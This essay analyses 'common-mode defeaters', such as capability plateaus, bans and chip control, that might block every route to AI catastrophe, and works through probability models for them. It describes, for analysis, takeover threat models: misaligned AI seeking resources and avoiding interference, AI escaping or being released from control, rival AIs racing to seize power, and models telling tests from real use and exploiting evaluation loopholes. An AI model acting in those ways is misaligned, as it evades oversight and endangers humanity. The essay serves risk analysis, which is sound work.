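# Common-mode defeaters: conditions that would block every route to AI catastrophe

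## The routes to AI catastrophe and what it means to block them all

A common-mode defeater is a single condition that would block every route from advanced AI to catastrophe. The main candidates are a lasting halt in AI progress, slow adoption, strong global coordination, control of the chips that AI runs on, defenses built with AI, and a benevolent leading actor who uses an early advantage to end the danger.

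Writers who expect AI catastrophe often argue that it could happen in several ways. An AI system might escape its developers' control. A terrorist might use a perfectly obedient one to make a pathogen, or two governments might fight a war with AI weapons. Or people might hand so much of the economy and the state over to machines that they can no longer take it back. Any one of these would be enough for catastrophe, so a critic who refutes one still has to answer the others. A common-mode defeater, if one exists, would let the critic answer all of them at once.

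### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe here means any of the three endpoints that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization (which some people may survive), or permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may stay alive and well fed.

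*AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's catalogue of the ways humanity might survive advanced AI, instead uses "catastrophe" for cases in which AI kills millions of people or more. A definition based on deaths includes a plague that kills fifty million people and then burns out, though the world would recover from it, and excludes a loss of power in which nobody dies. Less capable AI systems could also cause a catastrophe of this kind, which makes it harder for any single condition to prevent every case.

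### Four routes

Misalignment has the longest history of the four. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 against giving machines purposes that diverge from human ones. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the modern argument to two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In the resulting scenario, developers train a very capable system whose goals come out wrong. The system plans to gain resources and avoid interference, since both would serve almost any goal it might have. Its overseers miss the problem or catch it late, and by then the system controls too much for anyone to stop it. Any of these steps can fail to happen,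 and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a capable AI need not seek power at all. But oversight has become less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers can miss a dangerous capability before release.

In misuse, the AI does what its user asks, and the user means harm. AI could give someone who wants to kill on a vast scale the skill they lack, and people could fail to contain the attack before it did irreparable damage. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not show that the models would help, and even a successful attack would be far from causing extinction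 or permanent collapse, because people live scattered across the globe and adapt. Rulers and companies could also misuse AI. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio points out that even if people knew how to control a superintelligent AI (one far beyond human ability), they would still lack the institutions to keep a person, a corporation or a government from abusing it.

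Multipolar conflict begins when several powers with advanced AI fear falling behind one another. Each hands military and strategic decisions to its AI systems faster than it can test them. In a crisis, one side strikes because waiting looks worse, and the two sides fight with weapons that AI has made faster or more destructive. The war ends in collapse. This route is the least established as a separate category. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate heading for war between AI-armed states. Sienicki and Sienicki come closest with "competitive deployment", in which rivalry and failed coordination lead to unsafe decisions about where to use AI.

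*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that requires no attack. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labor and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI does the work and the fighting, that reason weakens, and so does the leverage that backs citizens' votes.

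The remaining steps make the loss worse. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI can pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. Losses in one domain also spread to others. Wealth from automated firms buys influence over law, new laws produce more such wealth, and culture shifts to suit both. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems will not suffice, because none of this requires an AI that seeks power. Companies in general could stop needing people even if every company's AI did exactly what the company wanted.

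In a related account, Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller AI-caused disruptions wear down society's resilience until a modest shock causes a collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, notes that they both assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI. So this slow route also needs AI that keeps getting better. Direct evidence for it is thin so far. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumors unaided after several months of working with AI, but this loss of skill is far from a loss of political power.

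### Many paths, any one sufficient

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the standard terms. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires several conditions to hold together, so it is at most as likely as the least likely condition. Joseph Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI has six such conditions. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough for disaster, so it is at least as likely as the most likely condition. The entry gives the AI researcher Nate Soares as an example of someone who sees AI risk this way.

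Kaj Sotala's 2018 chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* works out the disjunctive form at length. In the usual story, a research group builds a generally intelligent AI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes, and takes over the world. Critics objected that this was one very specific story with many details, each of which made it less likely. Sotala agreed, and responded by varying the details. He considered how much of an advantage the AI needs (enough for complete world domination, or only enough to kill ten million people), where its abilities come from, how it gets free, and how many such AIs there are.

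An AI might get free of human control in several ways. It might escape. Its owners might release it because a competitor has done so and is making money, because they trust it, or because they are dying and desperate. Or it might officially remain an adviser, but one whose advice has never been wrong, so that no employee will risk their job by overruling it. A proof that no AI could break out of a well-built box would rule out only the escape. Showing that general superintelligence is impossible would also leave some routes open, because an AI that excelled only at social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare might still do enough damage to cause a catastrophe.

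Sotala also varies the number of AIs, and one result resembles an arms race. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world given enough time to prepare. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has its best chance if it moves early, even if that chance is poor.

A long list of routes makes catastrophe likely only if some of them are plausible on their own, and where two routes overlap, the overlap counts only once. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that support for one step of a pathway does not carry over to the whole pathway. Sotala's scenarios mostly concern AI systems that act against human interests, so they are variations within misalignment, while the four-route argument applies his reasoning to whole routes. But in all of his scenarios, somebody has built an AI capable enough to do enormous harm.

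### A shared cause that stops harms

Reliability engineers have long dealt with components that look independent but are not. If a plant has three backup pumps that each fail one time in a hundred when needed, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if the pumps share a power supply that fails one time in a thousand, the chance of losing all three is about one in a thousand, and a fourth pump on the same supply would hardly change it.

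The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures*, a textbook chapter, lists typical causes such as vibration, contaminants, miscalibration and bad maintenance, and warns that a classical reliability model can dangerously underestimate risk when they are present. Examples from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, include the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and a 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse plant, which lost its main and auxiliary feedwater together.

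AI safety researchers already use the idea in this original sense. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes to find out how much their failures overlap. The overlap matters because safeguards that all fail under the same conditions protect no better than one of them.

In a disjunctive argument for AI catastrophe, the routes back one another up like redundant pumps, so if misalignment never happens, misuse still might. A common-mode defeater is a single condition that would stop every route from ending in catastrophe, much as a power cut would stop every pump, though here the effect is good. The name combines "common mode", an engineer's near-synonym for "common cause", with "defeater", which philosophers use for a consideration that undercuts the grounds for a belief. Here "defeater" refers to a condition in the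 world. The combined phrase, shortened here to "common defeater", is not a standard term in the AI literature.

### Three tests for a candidate

Coverage is the set of routes that a condition blocks. A vaccine that worked against every virus would be a great protection against engineered plagues but would do nothing for citizens whose government no longer needs them, so it is a partial defeater, one that leaves some routes open. A condition's definition can also guarantee its coverage. Cappelen and colleagues interpret a "technical plateau" strongly enough that it rules out destruction by terrorists with AI as well as by rogue AI. Whether a real halt in progress would come early enough to match that definition is a factual question.

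A condition's strength depends on how probable catastrophe remains while the condition holds. This remaining probability is the condition's leak, and hardly any condition would reduce it to zero. A treaty that every country signs but one secretly breaks has full coverage on paper and a large leak.

Duration is how long the condition lasts compared with the danger. A ten-year halt mostly postpones the catastrophe if the world is no better prepared when it ends, but it may be very valuable if people use the time well.

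Candidates also differ in how they cover the routes, which affects all three tests. Some conditions remove something every route needs. If nobody can build dangerously capable AI, there is no such system to go wrong, to misuse, to fight with or to depend on, and nobody has to understand the four routes to block them. But what counts as dangerous depends on the route. Each route has its own danger threshold, the lowest level of AI capability at which it becomes possible, and these thresholds may be far apart. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy, whereas an AI takeover needs a good deal of it. Halting AI development between those two thresholds would block takeover but leave misuse possible.

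Defense works differently, because each route needs its own countermeasure. Monitoring might catch a misaligned system, but the other routes would require stockpiled vaccines, arms control and new political institutions. A failure in any of these defenses leaves a route open. Defense becomes a common defeater only if something makes them all succeed together, such as trustworthy AI working on every one of them. The engineers' original worry would then apply again, since a flaw in that AI would weaken all the defenses at once.

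To see how the tests work, suppose that every advanced AI chip requires a certain gas, that a single well supplies all of it, and that the well runs dry tomorrow. Chip production would stop, but the chips already in use would keep running.

A hardware shortage that kept developers from building much larger systems would block several routes to AI catastrophe, but not all of them. It would reduce the risk from misalignment if systems become dangerous only at a scale that existing chips can't reach. It would also stall gradual disempowerment, because a fixed stock of chips can replace only so many workers. But it would come too late to prevent misuse if today's models are already sufficient for a terrible attack. Conflict would also remain possible, since scarcity would give people a reason to fight over the remaining chips.

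To illustrate strength, suppose the chance of catastrophe over the next decade would have been 10% if the gas had been available, and is 2% if the shortage lasts the whole decade. The remaining 2% is the leak, and most of it comes from misuse and conflict.

This block might not last. It would help that the world's stock of chips would shrink every year as old ones wore out. But a substitute for the gas would be very valuable, and chemists everywhere would be looking for one. If they found it after eight years, chip production would resume. By then programmers would have learned to do more with fewer chips, so the first new factories could bring dangerous systems within reach sooner than the old ones would have.

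## How a shared defeater limits the probability of catastrophe

A disjunctive argument gets stronger with each route added. Suppose each of the four routes has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that none does is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the chance of catastrophe is 59%. With ten such routes, it would be 89%. Anyone who keeps thinking of new routes can seemingly bring the total as close to certainty as they like.

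A common defeater sets a limit. Call it D, and write P(D) for the probability that it holds. If D blocks every route, catastrophe can happen only when D fails, so:

P(catastrophe) = (1 − P(D)) × conditional risk

The conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that D fails. It cannot exceed 100%, so the probability of catastrophe cannot exceed 1 − P(D). Adding more routes can raise the conditional risk, but it does not change this limit.

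### The same routes with a shared cause

Suppose a common defeater holds with probability 60% and closes every route while it holds. When it fails, each of the four routes has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others. Each route's overall probability is still 0.4 × 50%, or 20%, but the probability of catastrophe by at least one route is now 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 37.5%. This total can't exceed 40%, the probability that the defeater fails, and even ten routes would leave it just under that limit.

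Someone who estimated every route correctly but treated them as independent would put the probability of catastrophe at 59%, more than 20 points too high. The routes in this example are correlated because they all need D to fail. If people learned that misuse was going to end in catastrophe, they could infer that D had failed and should raise their estimate for each of the other routes from 20% to 50%.

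Conversely, anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% must put the chance that at least one common defeater holds at 10% or less.

The limit is useful only if people can estimate P(D), the probability of the defeater, without first estimating the chance of catastrophe. "Nothing terrible happens" would block every route, but estimating its probability means estimating the chance of catastrophe. A halt in AI progress or a treaty is a better candidate, since there is separate evidence about how technologies stall and how treaties fare.

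Few real conditions block everything, so the formula needs a second term for the leak, the probability of catastrophe while D holds:

P(catastrophe) = (1 − P(D)) × conditional risk + P(D) × leak

With a leak of 5%, the example gains 0.6 × 5%, or 3 points, and the total becomes 40.5%, which is above the old cap. The new cap is 43%, which is 40 points for the cases where D fails plus 3 for the leak.

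### Several defeaters at once

When there are several common defeaters, the probability of catastrophe is at most the probability that none of them holds. This cap depends on how often the defeaters hold together, as well as on their separate probabilities. Suppose one has a probability of 30% and another 20%. If they are independent, the cap is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. If they never hold together, the chance that one of them holds is 50%, so the cap is also 50%. If the less likely one holds only when the other does, it does not lower the cap, which stays at 70%.

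If we know only the probability of each defeater, the lowest cap we can guarantee on the probability of catastrophe is 1 minus the largest of those probabilities. To set a lower cap, we need some knowledge of how likely the defeaters are to occur together.

Two defeaters can overlap almost completely or hardly at all. A ban on training very large AI systems might be enforceable only where governments already control the chips, in which case it would add little protection beyond chip control. A lasting halt in AI progress and early stabilization by a leading actor can hardly happen together, since the leader needs the kind of AI that the halt rules out. The probability that at least one of them happens is therefore close to the sum of their separate probabilities.

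### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues deal with the overlap by taking the defeaters in order. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The argument covers the next few thousand years.

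Humanity survives if either premise is false. The paper describes four ways this could happen, called "survival stories". Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a technical plateau), or humanity may ban the research that would make it that powerful (a cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals may not lead it to destroy humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would (oversight).

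The calculation resembles tossing four biased coins in turn. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. The relevant probability for each coin is its chance of landing tails given that the earlier ones did. Cappelen and colleagues explain why with a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue. If both send a boat, the second makes no difference to the castaway's survival, so the second company contributes only the chance that it sends a boat when the first does not.

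They then work out the result for several imaginary people with different opinions. In the table below, the cap is the chance that both plateaus fail, and the conditional risk is the chance that alignment and oversight then fail too. These two columns follow from their numbers, and the last column is the product of the two.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Cap | Alignment | Oversight | Conditional risk | Humanity destroyed |
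|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.216 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.665 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.4788 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.6561 |

The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan nearly agree about the cap on the probability of catastrophe. But the alignment fan's estimate of that probability is much lower, at about 22% compared with 48%, because the alignment fan thinks humanity would probably cope with extremely powerful AI if it came.

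Two of the paper's figures need correcting. For a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each story between 5% and 25%, the paper puts the chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75⁴; getting 24% would take a fifth story. The paper also has the strong optimist rating survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that number is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival, 99.99%, is only about three times the pessimist's, which is about 34%.

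Neither slip affects the paper's main conclusion that the chance of destruction is significant, at least 5% or so. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. The cap on the probability of destruction is then at least 20%, and to keep the total under 5% one must believe that alignment or oversight would succeed at least 75% of the time. Cappelen and colleagues think this is a strong opinion about either, given the difficulties they raise. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that they have not shown alignment to be so hard.

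### Why only the plateaus set a cap

Under either plateau, nobody has an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, whether by its own choice or in a terrorist's hands. The plateaus are therefore common defeaters, at least as Cappelen and colleagues define them. Alignment and oversight matter only once such AI exists, and both concern the AI's own goals. An AI with no goal of harming anyone might still do the planning for a user who wants to cause harm, or for two governments at war. So these two layers lower the conditional risk by an amount that depends on how much of that risk comes from misalignment.

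In the earlier example, the common defeater had a 60% chance of holding, and each of the four routes had a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe if the defeater failed. If researchers solved alignment completely without affecting the other routes, the total probability of catastrophe would fall only from 37.5% to 35%. Raising the common defeater's probability from 60% to 70% would instead lower the total to about 28%.

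But this assumes the four routes are equally dangerous. If misalignment had a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe when the defeater fails, and each of the other routes had a 5% chance, solving alignment would cut the total probability of catastrophe from about 37% to about 6%. Someone who believes misalignment is nearly the whole problem has good reason to care more about alignment than about caps.

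### Missing stories and leaks

Multiplying the four failure chances gives the right answer only if there is no fifth way to survive. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) describes one that doesn't fit neatly into the list. In this scenario, many superhuman AI systems exist, a good number of them are misaligned, and humans can no longer disable them, but none takes over because the others would stop any that tried. Humanity survives without a plateau, general alignment, or oversight in any normal sense.

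Nobody can put a sensible probability on scenarios they have not thought of, so adding a story called "humanity survives in some other way" would not make up for the survival stories left out. Dung concludes that adding up the survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk. Adding up the ways AI might destroy humanity gives a lower bound, because people will overlook some of those too. He proposes using both methods. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

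In *Responses to Critics* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this and are willing to count the standoff between AI systems as a fifth story, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. Someone who lists the obvious reasons why a friend might miss a party (illness, a better party, no babysitter) has usually accounted for most of the probability that the friend will miss it, even though there are other possible reasons.

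The estimate can also be too low, because a survival story may come true without preventing catastrophe. Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), gives the example of a technical plateau in a world that uses weaker AI everywhere, and compares it to a financial crisis. Banks gradually reduced their cash reserves, which did no visible harm for years because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Eventually reserves were so low that a shock brought the system down. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes a similar loss of resilience from AI, which a halt in AI progress would not undo.

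The method gives a true upper bound only if every survival story guarantees survival. Cappelen and colleagues define a technical plateau so that it does. If relatively weak AI drives humanity extinct over several centuries, then it was powerful enough to do so, and there was never a technical plateau in their sense.

The definition removes the leak only by making the plateau less likely. Suppose AI progress has a 60% chance of halting, and 5% of the worlds where it halts end in catastrophe anyway. One can count every halt as the defeater, with a probability of 60% and a leak of 5%, or count only the halts that don't end in catastrophe, with a probability of 57% and no leak. Both give a cap of 43%. Mistakes come from mixing the two, for instance by taking the 60% from a forecast about AI progress and the zero leak from a definition.

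### Soares and the competence of humanity

In 2022 Nate Soares argued that the chance of ruin from AI within our lifetimes is above 90%, counting misalignment alone. Because a common defeater would block every route to catastrophe, he must then put the chance that at least one common defeater holds below 10%.

He argues that survival requires many things to go right. Some use of an early, controllable AI must be able to protect the world, and a leading organization must know of that use and accept it. That organization needs enough time, so its rivals must be either years behind or unusually cautious. Governments must not interfere. Researchers must notice every fatal technical problem early enough to solve it, and they must do much of that work before there is an advanced AI to study. The organization's managers must tell real solutions from fake ones while under great pressure to go ahead,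 and nobody there may leak the technology.

If these conditions were independent, the chance of survival would shrink toward zero as the list grew, just as the chance of catastrophe grows as routes are added. Soares concedes that they are correlated, since a world that can solve one of these problems is probably better at solving the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. He attributes the correlation to humanity's competence, so however many problems he lists, he can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. The only thing he knows of that could defeat his whole argument is humanity quickly becoming far more competent about AI.

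Suppose, for illustration, that survival requires ten things to go right. There is a 10% chance that humanity proves competent, in which case each has a 95% chance of going right. Otherwise each has a 30% chance. Averaged over both cases, each has a 36.5% chance, and treating the ten as independent puts the chance of survival at about 1 in 24,000. The correct figure under these assumptions is about 6%, almost all of which comes from the case where humanity is competent.

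Soares thinks such competence is unlikely. He points to the COVID pandemic, when the US government at first banned private testing and seized protective equipment that states had bought. He also doesn't expect a frightening AI accident to make people take the danger seriously, since the pandemic was itself a warning and the response to it was poor. The pandemic is some evidence for his view, but one country's handling of one disease is a narrow basis for judging how every government would respond to AI.

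Competence is also not quite a common defeater, because a competent world could still be unlucky or find the problem too hard. But competence makes many blocking conditions more likely at once, from a working treaty to defenses built in advance. This correlation helps Soares's critics when they consider his list of requirements, but works against them when they offer their own list of defeaters.

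### Defeaters that fail together

Suppose that humanity has three common defeaters available and that catastrophe follows if all three fail. There is a 30% chance that the world is competent, in which case each defeater succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise each succeeds only 10% of the time. Overall, each has a 31% chance of success. Treating them as independent gives 0.69³, a 33% chance of catastrophe. But the correct calculation has to treat the two kinds of world separately:

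0.3 × 0.2³ + 0.7 × 0.9³ ≈ 51%

In the competent world, catastrophe is very unlikely, so more defeaters would hardly help. In the incompetent world, three weak defeaters leave a 73% chance of catastrophe. A fourth defeater of the same kind would lower the overall probability of catastrophe to 46%. Raising the chance of a competent world from 30% to 40% would instead lower it to 44%.

The same result appears in the survival-story method as a series of falling estimates. Each defeater has a 31% chance at first. If one fails, the world is probably not a competent one, so the next has only a 16% chance. If that fails too, the third has an 11% chance. The moderate optimist in the table gives every story 50%, including oversight after the other three have failed. That may be reasonable for the story considered after a technical plateau has failed to occur, since whether AI progress plateaus depends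 mostly on science. It is harder to defend for oversight in a world that has already tried and failed both to ban powerful AI and to align it. Cappelen and colleagues note that AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to align and to oversee.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai advise researchers to favor safeguards that fail for different reasons, often even over more reliable ones. The three-defeater example supports this advice. Replacing one of the defeaters with a technical plateau that has a 20% chance but does not depend on competence lowers the risk of catastrophe from 51% to 46%, even though the plateau is less likely to succeed than the defeater it replaces.

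The mathematics comes from software engineering, where separate teams sometimes write the same program for a critical system so that if one version fails another can take over. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed that such versions do not fail independently, even when the teams never meet, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the problem gets worse the more this difficulty varies. The chance that two versions fail together is the square of their average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty. For AI defeaters, the world's competence corresponds to the input. Two of the three defeaters above would fail together 48% of the time if they were independent. The variance adds 10 percentage points, bringing the chance to 58%.

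Correlation between failures can also reduce risk. Software teams that use very different methods may find different inputs hard, so according to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, their programs could in theory do better together than programs that fail independently. Oversight and a ban on AI research may be a similar pair of defeaters. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible causes of a ban, so a small failure of oversight makes a ban more likely.

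Successful oversight makes a ban on AI development less likely. In one scenario, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since there is no disaster, nobody stops AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

It is hard to know whether correlations among real defeaters raise or lower the probability of catastrophe overall. Even for software, which engineers can test on thousands of inputs, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* describes the assumption of independence as untenable and the actual dependence as hard to assess. Nobody can repeat history to measure how often a treaty and a chip embargo fail together. Without that knowledge, only the guaranteed cap is safe to use. For three leak-free defeaters at 31% each, the cap is 69%, well above the true 51% and more than twice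 the 33% that independence would give.

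## A plateau in AI capabilities

A capability plateau is a lasting halt in AI progress for technical or scientific reasons, so unlike a ban on research or chip sales, it doesn't require anyone to cooperate.

To be a common defeater, a plateau must keep the best available AI below the danger threshold of every route. If C is the capability of the best system and T₁ to T₄ are the thresholds of the four routes, the condition is:

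C < min(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

This must stay true for as long as people keep trying to build something better.

C covers everything people can get a system to do, so it can keep growing after the last successful training run as users write better instructions, connect models to better tools and combine many models into teams. The thresholds can also change. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper, someone who wants to make a pathogen needs less help, so the misuse threshold falls even if AI doesn't improve.

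### A halt at human level

AI could cause a catastrophe even if it never becomes much more intelligent than people. Many people who doubt that it will cause one also doubt that it will ever be that intelligent. Cappelen and colleagues point to "supernumerosity", a term they take from a 2024 paper by Bales and colleagues. They imagine millions of human-level AI systems, none smarter than a capable person, controlling weapons and large parts of the economy. Strategic competition between these systems and humanity could still end in destruction.

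Running a copy of an AI system takes far less computing power than training the system. Suppose a company trains a human-level system on 100,000 chips, and each copy needs ten chips to run. The same chips can run 10,000 copies. If these work around the clock, they put in as many hours as about 42,000 people with full-time jobs. If the number of chips doubled every year for ten years, the same design could do the work of about 43 million people without any improvement in capability.

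Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI replace ordinary workers, soldiers and officials, so a plateau at human level would not prevent it.

Misuse may need only one narrow skill, such as designing a contagious virus. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a weak AI that adds slightly to the abilities of an already very powerful terrorist group, enough for the group to threaten humanity. They suggest that one might count this as destruction by something other than AI, but relabeling the case does not prevent it. The case also shows that the misuse threshold depends on the user, since a more capable group needs less help from the AI.

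### Arguments for a plateau

One argument is that "superintelligence" makes no sense. Intelligence involves learning, reasoning, language, creativity and more, and these may not add up to a single quantity. If so, "more intelligent than any human" has no clear meaning. Cappelen and colleagues find this challenge in a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers. They reply, using an example from Nick Bostrom, that a being with the same thoughts as a human, but a trillion times faster, would be superintelligent in a clear sense.

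An AI model's abilities can differ somewhat between domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the OpenAI model a record score of 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where a rival model scores 167. But no route to catastrophe depends on there being a single scale of intelligence, because a system that is superhuman at ten dangerous tasks is dangerous however its scores are combined.

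A better argument for a plateau is that each improvement takes much more computing than the last. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computing used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, cutting the error by a tenth takes about eight times as much computing, and halving it takes about a million times as much. At some point developers must run out of money, chips or electricity.

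Electricity is already a constraint. According to the International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook, as Asianet Newsable summarized it in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting the growth of data centers. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support.

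Yet the same outlook projects that data centers will double their electricity use by 2030, to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the increase. If chips also did 30% more work per unit of electricity each year for five years, doubling the electricity would provide about seven times as much computing. By Kaplan's formula, that would cut the error by only about a tenth. So if larger training runs were the only source of progress, physical limits would be a good reason to expect a sharp slowdown.

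Developers can also improve AI by spending computing on something other than predicting more text. Since September 2024 they have released "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering and are trained largely by practicing on problems with checkable answers. Cappelen and colleagues also note that a smooth fall in error can bring abrupt gains in ability, so a small improvement on Kaplan's measure may make a large practical difference.

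One argument for a plateau is that the supply of human text is limited, and developers have already used much of the best of it. Models could generate more text, but Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on generated text gradually forget features of the original data. This is a serious problem for models that learn by imitation, but less serious where models can practice on problems whose answers can be checked without human text, such as mathematical proofs that a proof checker can verify.

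In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced mathematical results that they could not have copied from human writing, because nobody had written them. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption of computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said that an internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

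These results also count against the view that larger language models will never learn to plan and that human-level AI needs a fundamentally new design. Cappelen and colleagues associate this view with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who could still be right about work that can't be checked quickly. A company, for example, may need years to discover that its strategy was bad. Progress might therefore stall in management and politics while it continues in mathematics and programming, where results are easier to check. That would slow gradual disempowerment, but it would be poor protection against misuse. AI could keep getting better at breaking into computers, for example, because it is easy to check whether an attack worked.

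In reply to the arguments about data and planning, Cappelen and colleagues say that such obstacles may matter for decades but hardly for the millennia their argument covers. This is less convincing to someone who only wants to know about the next twenty years, because a thirty-year obstacle that appeared soon enough would be as good as a permanent one.

AI progress could also stop for lack of funding. Cappelen and colleagues note that science needs investment, talent and the right norms, so a funding halt falls somewhere between a technical and a cultural plateau. It would be easy to reverse, because the chips, the published methods and most of the researchers would still be there when investors came back.

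There is some historical precedent for a plateau. Airliner speeds rose rapidly for decades but have not increased since around 1960, except in a few supersonic aircraft that airlines gave up. Engineers could identify that barrier in advance because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, but nobody has identified a comparable barrier just above today's AI. Human brains show that physics allows human-level intelligence on about 20 watts, so any plateau below that level would have to come from a failure of engineering.

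### The pace of progress in 2026

The research organization Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 on this scale, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026 and found that scores rose by 14 points a year. The earlier, non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

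Extended to mid-November 2026, the trend line reaches 168, and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model runs from about 164 to 174. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which is at the top of that interval and about five months ahead of the trend line. A single high score is weak evidence that progress is speeding up, but a plateau would produce scores below the line.

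Scores on some individual tests have risen faster. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a best score of 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. An earlier Anthropic model scored below 10% in early 2026. A test this close to its maximum can't measure much more progress, so flat scores on it would be little evidence of a plateau.

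Gains on tests also exaggerate gains in usefulness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard it sets for its employees. So AI is further from replacing ordinary staff than its test scores suggest.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

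Cappelen and colleagues think superintelligence is possible mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Each improvement speeds up the next, and capabilities could grow exponentially. If they did, this growth would probably overcome the obstacles that might otherwise cause a plateau.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) contribute to its research. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that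 runs finished models for users.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that humans are still central to AI development. Agents do much better on some tasks than on others, which helps to explain why. If agents instantly did half the work of a research project, the project would still take half as long as before, because people would have to do the other half.

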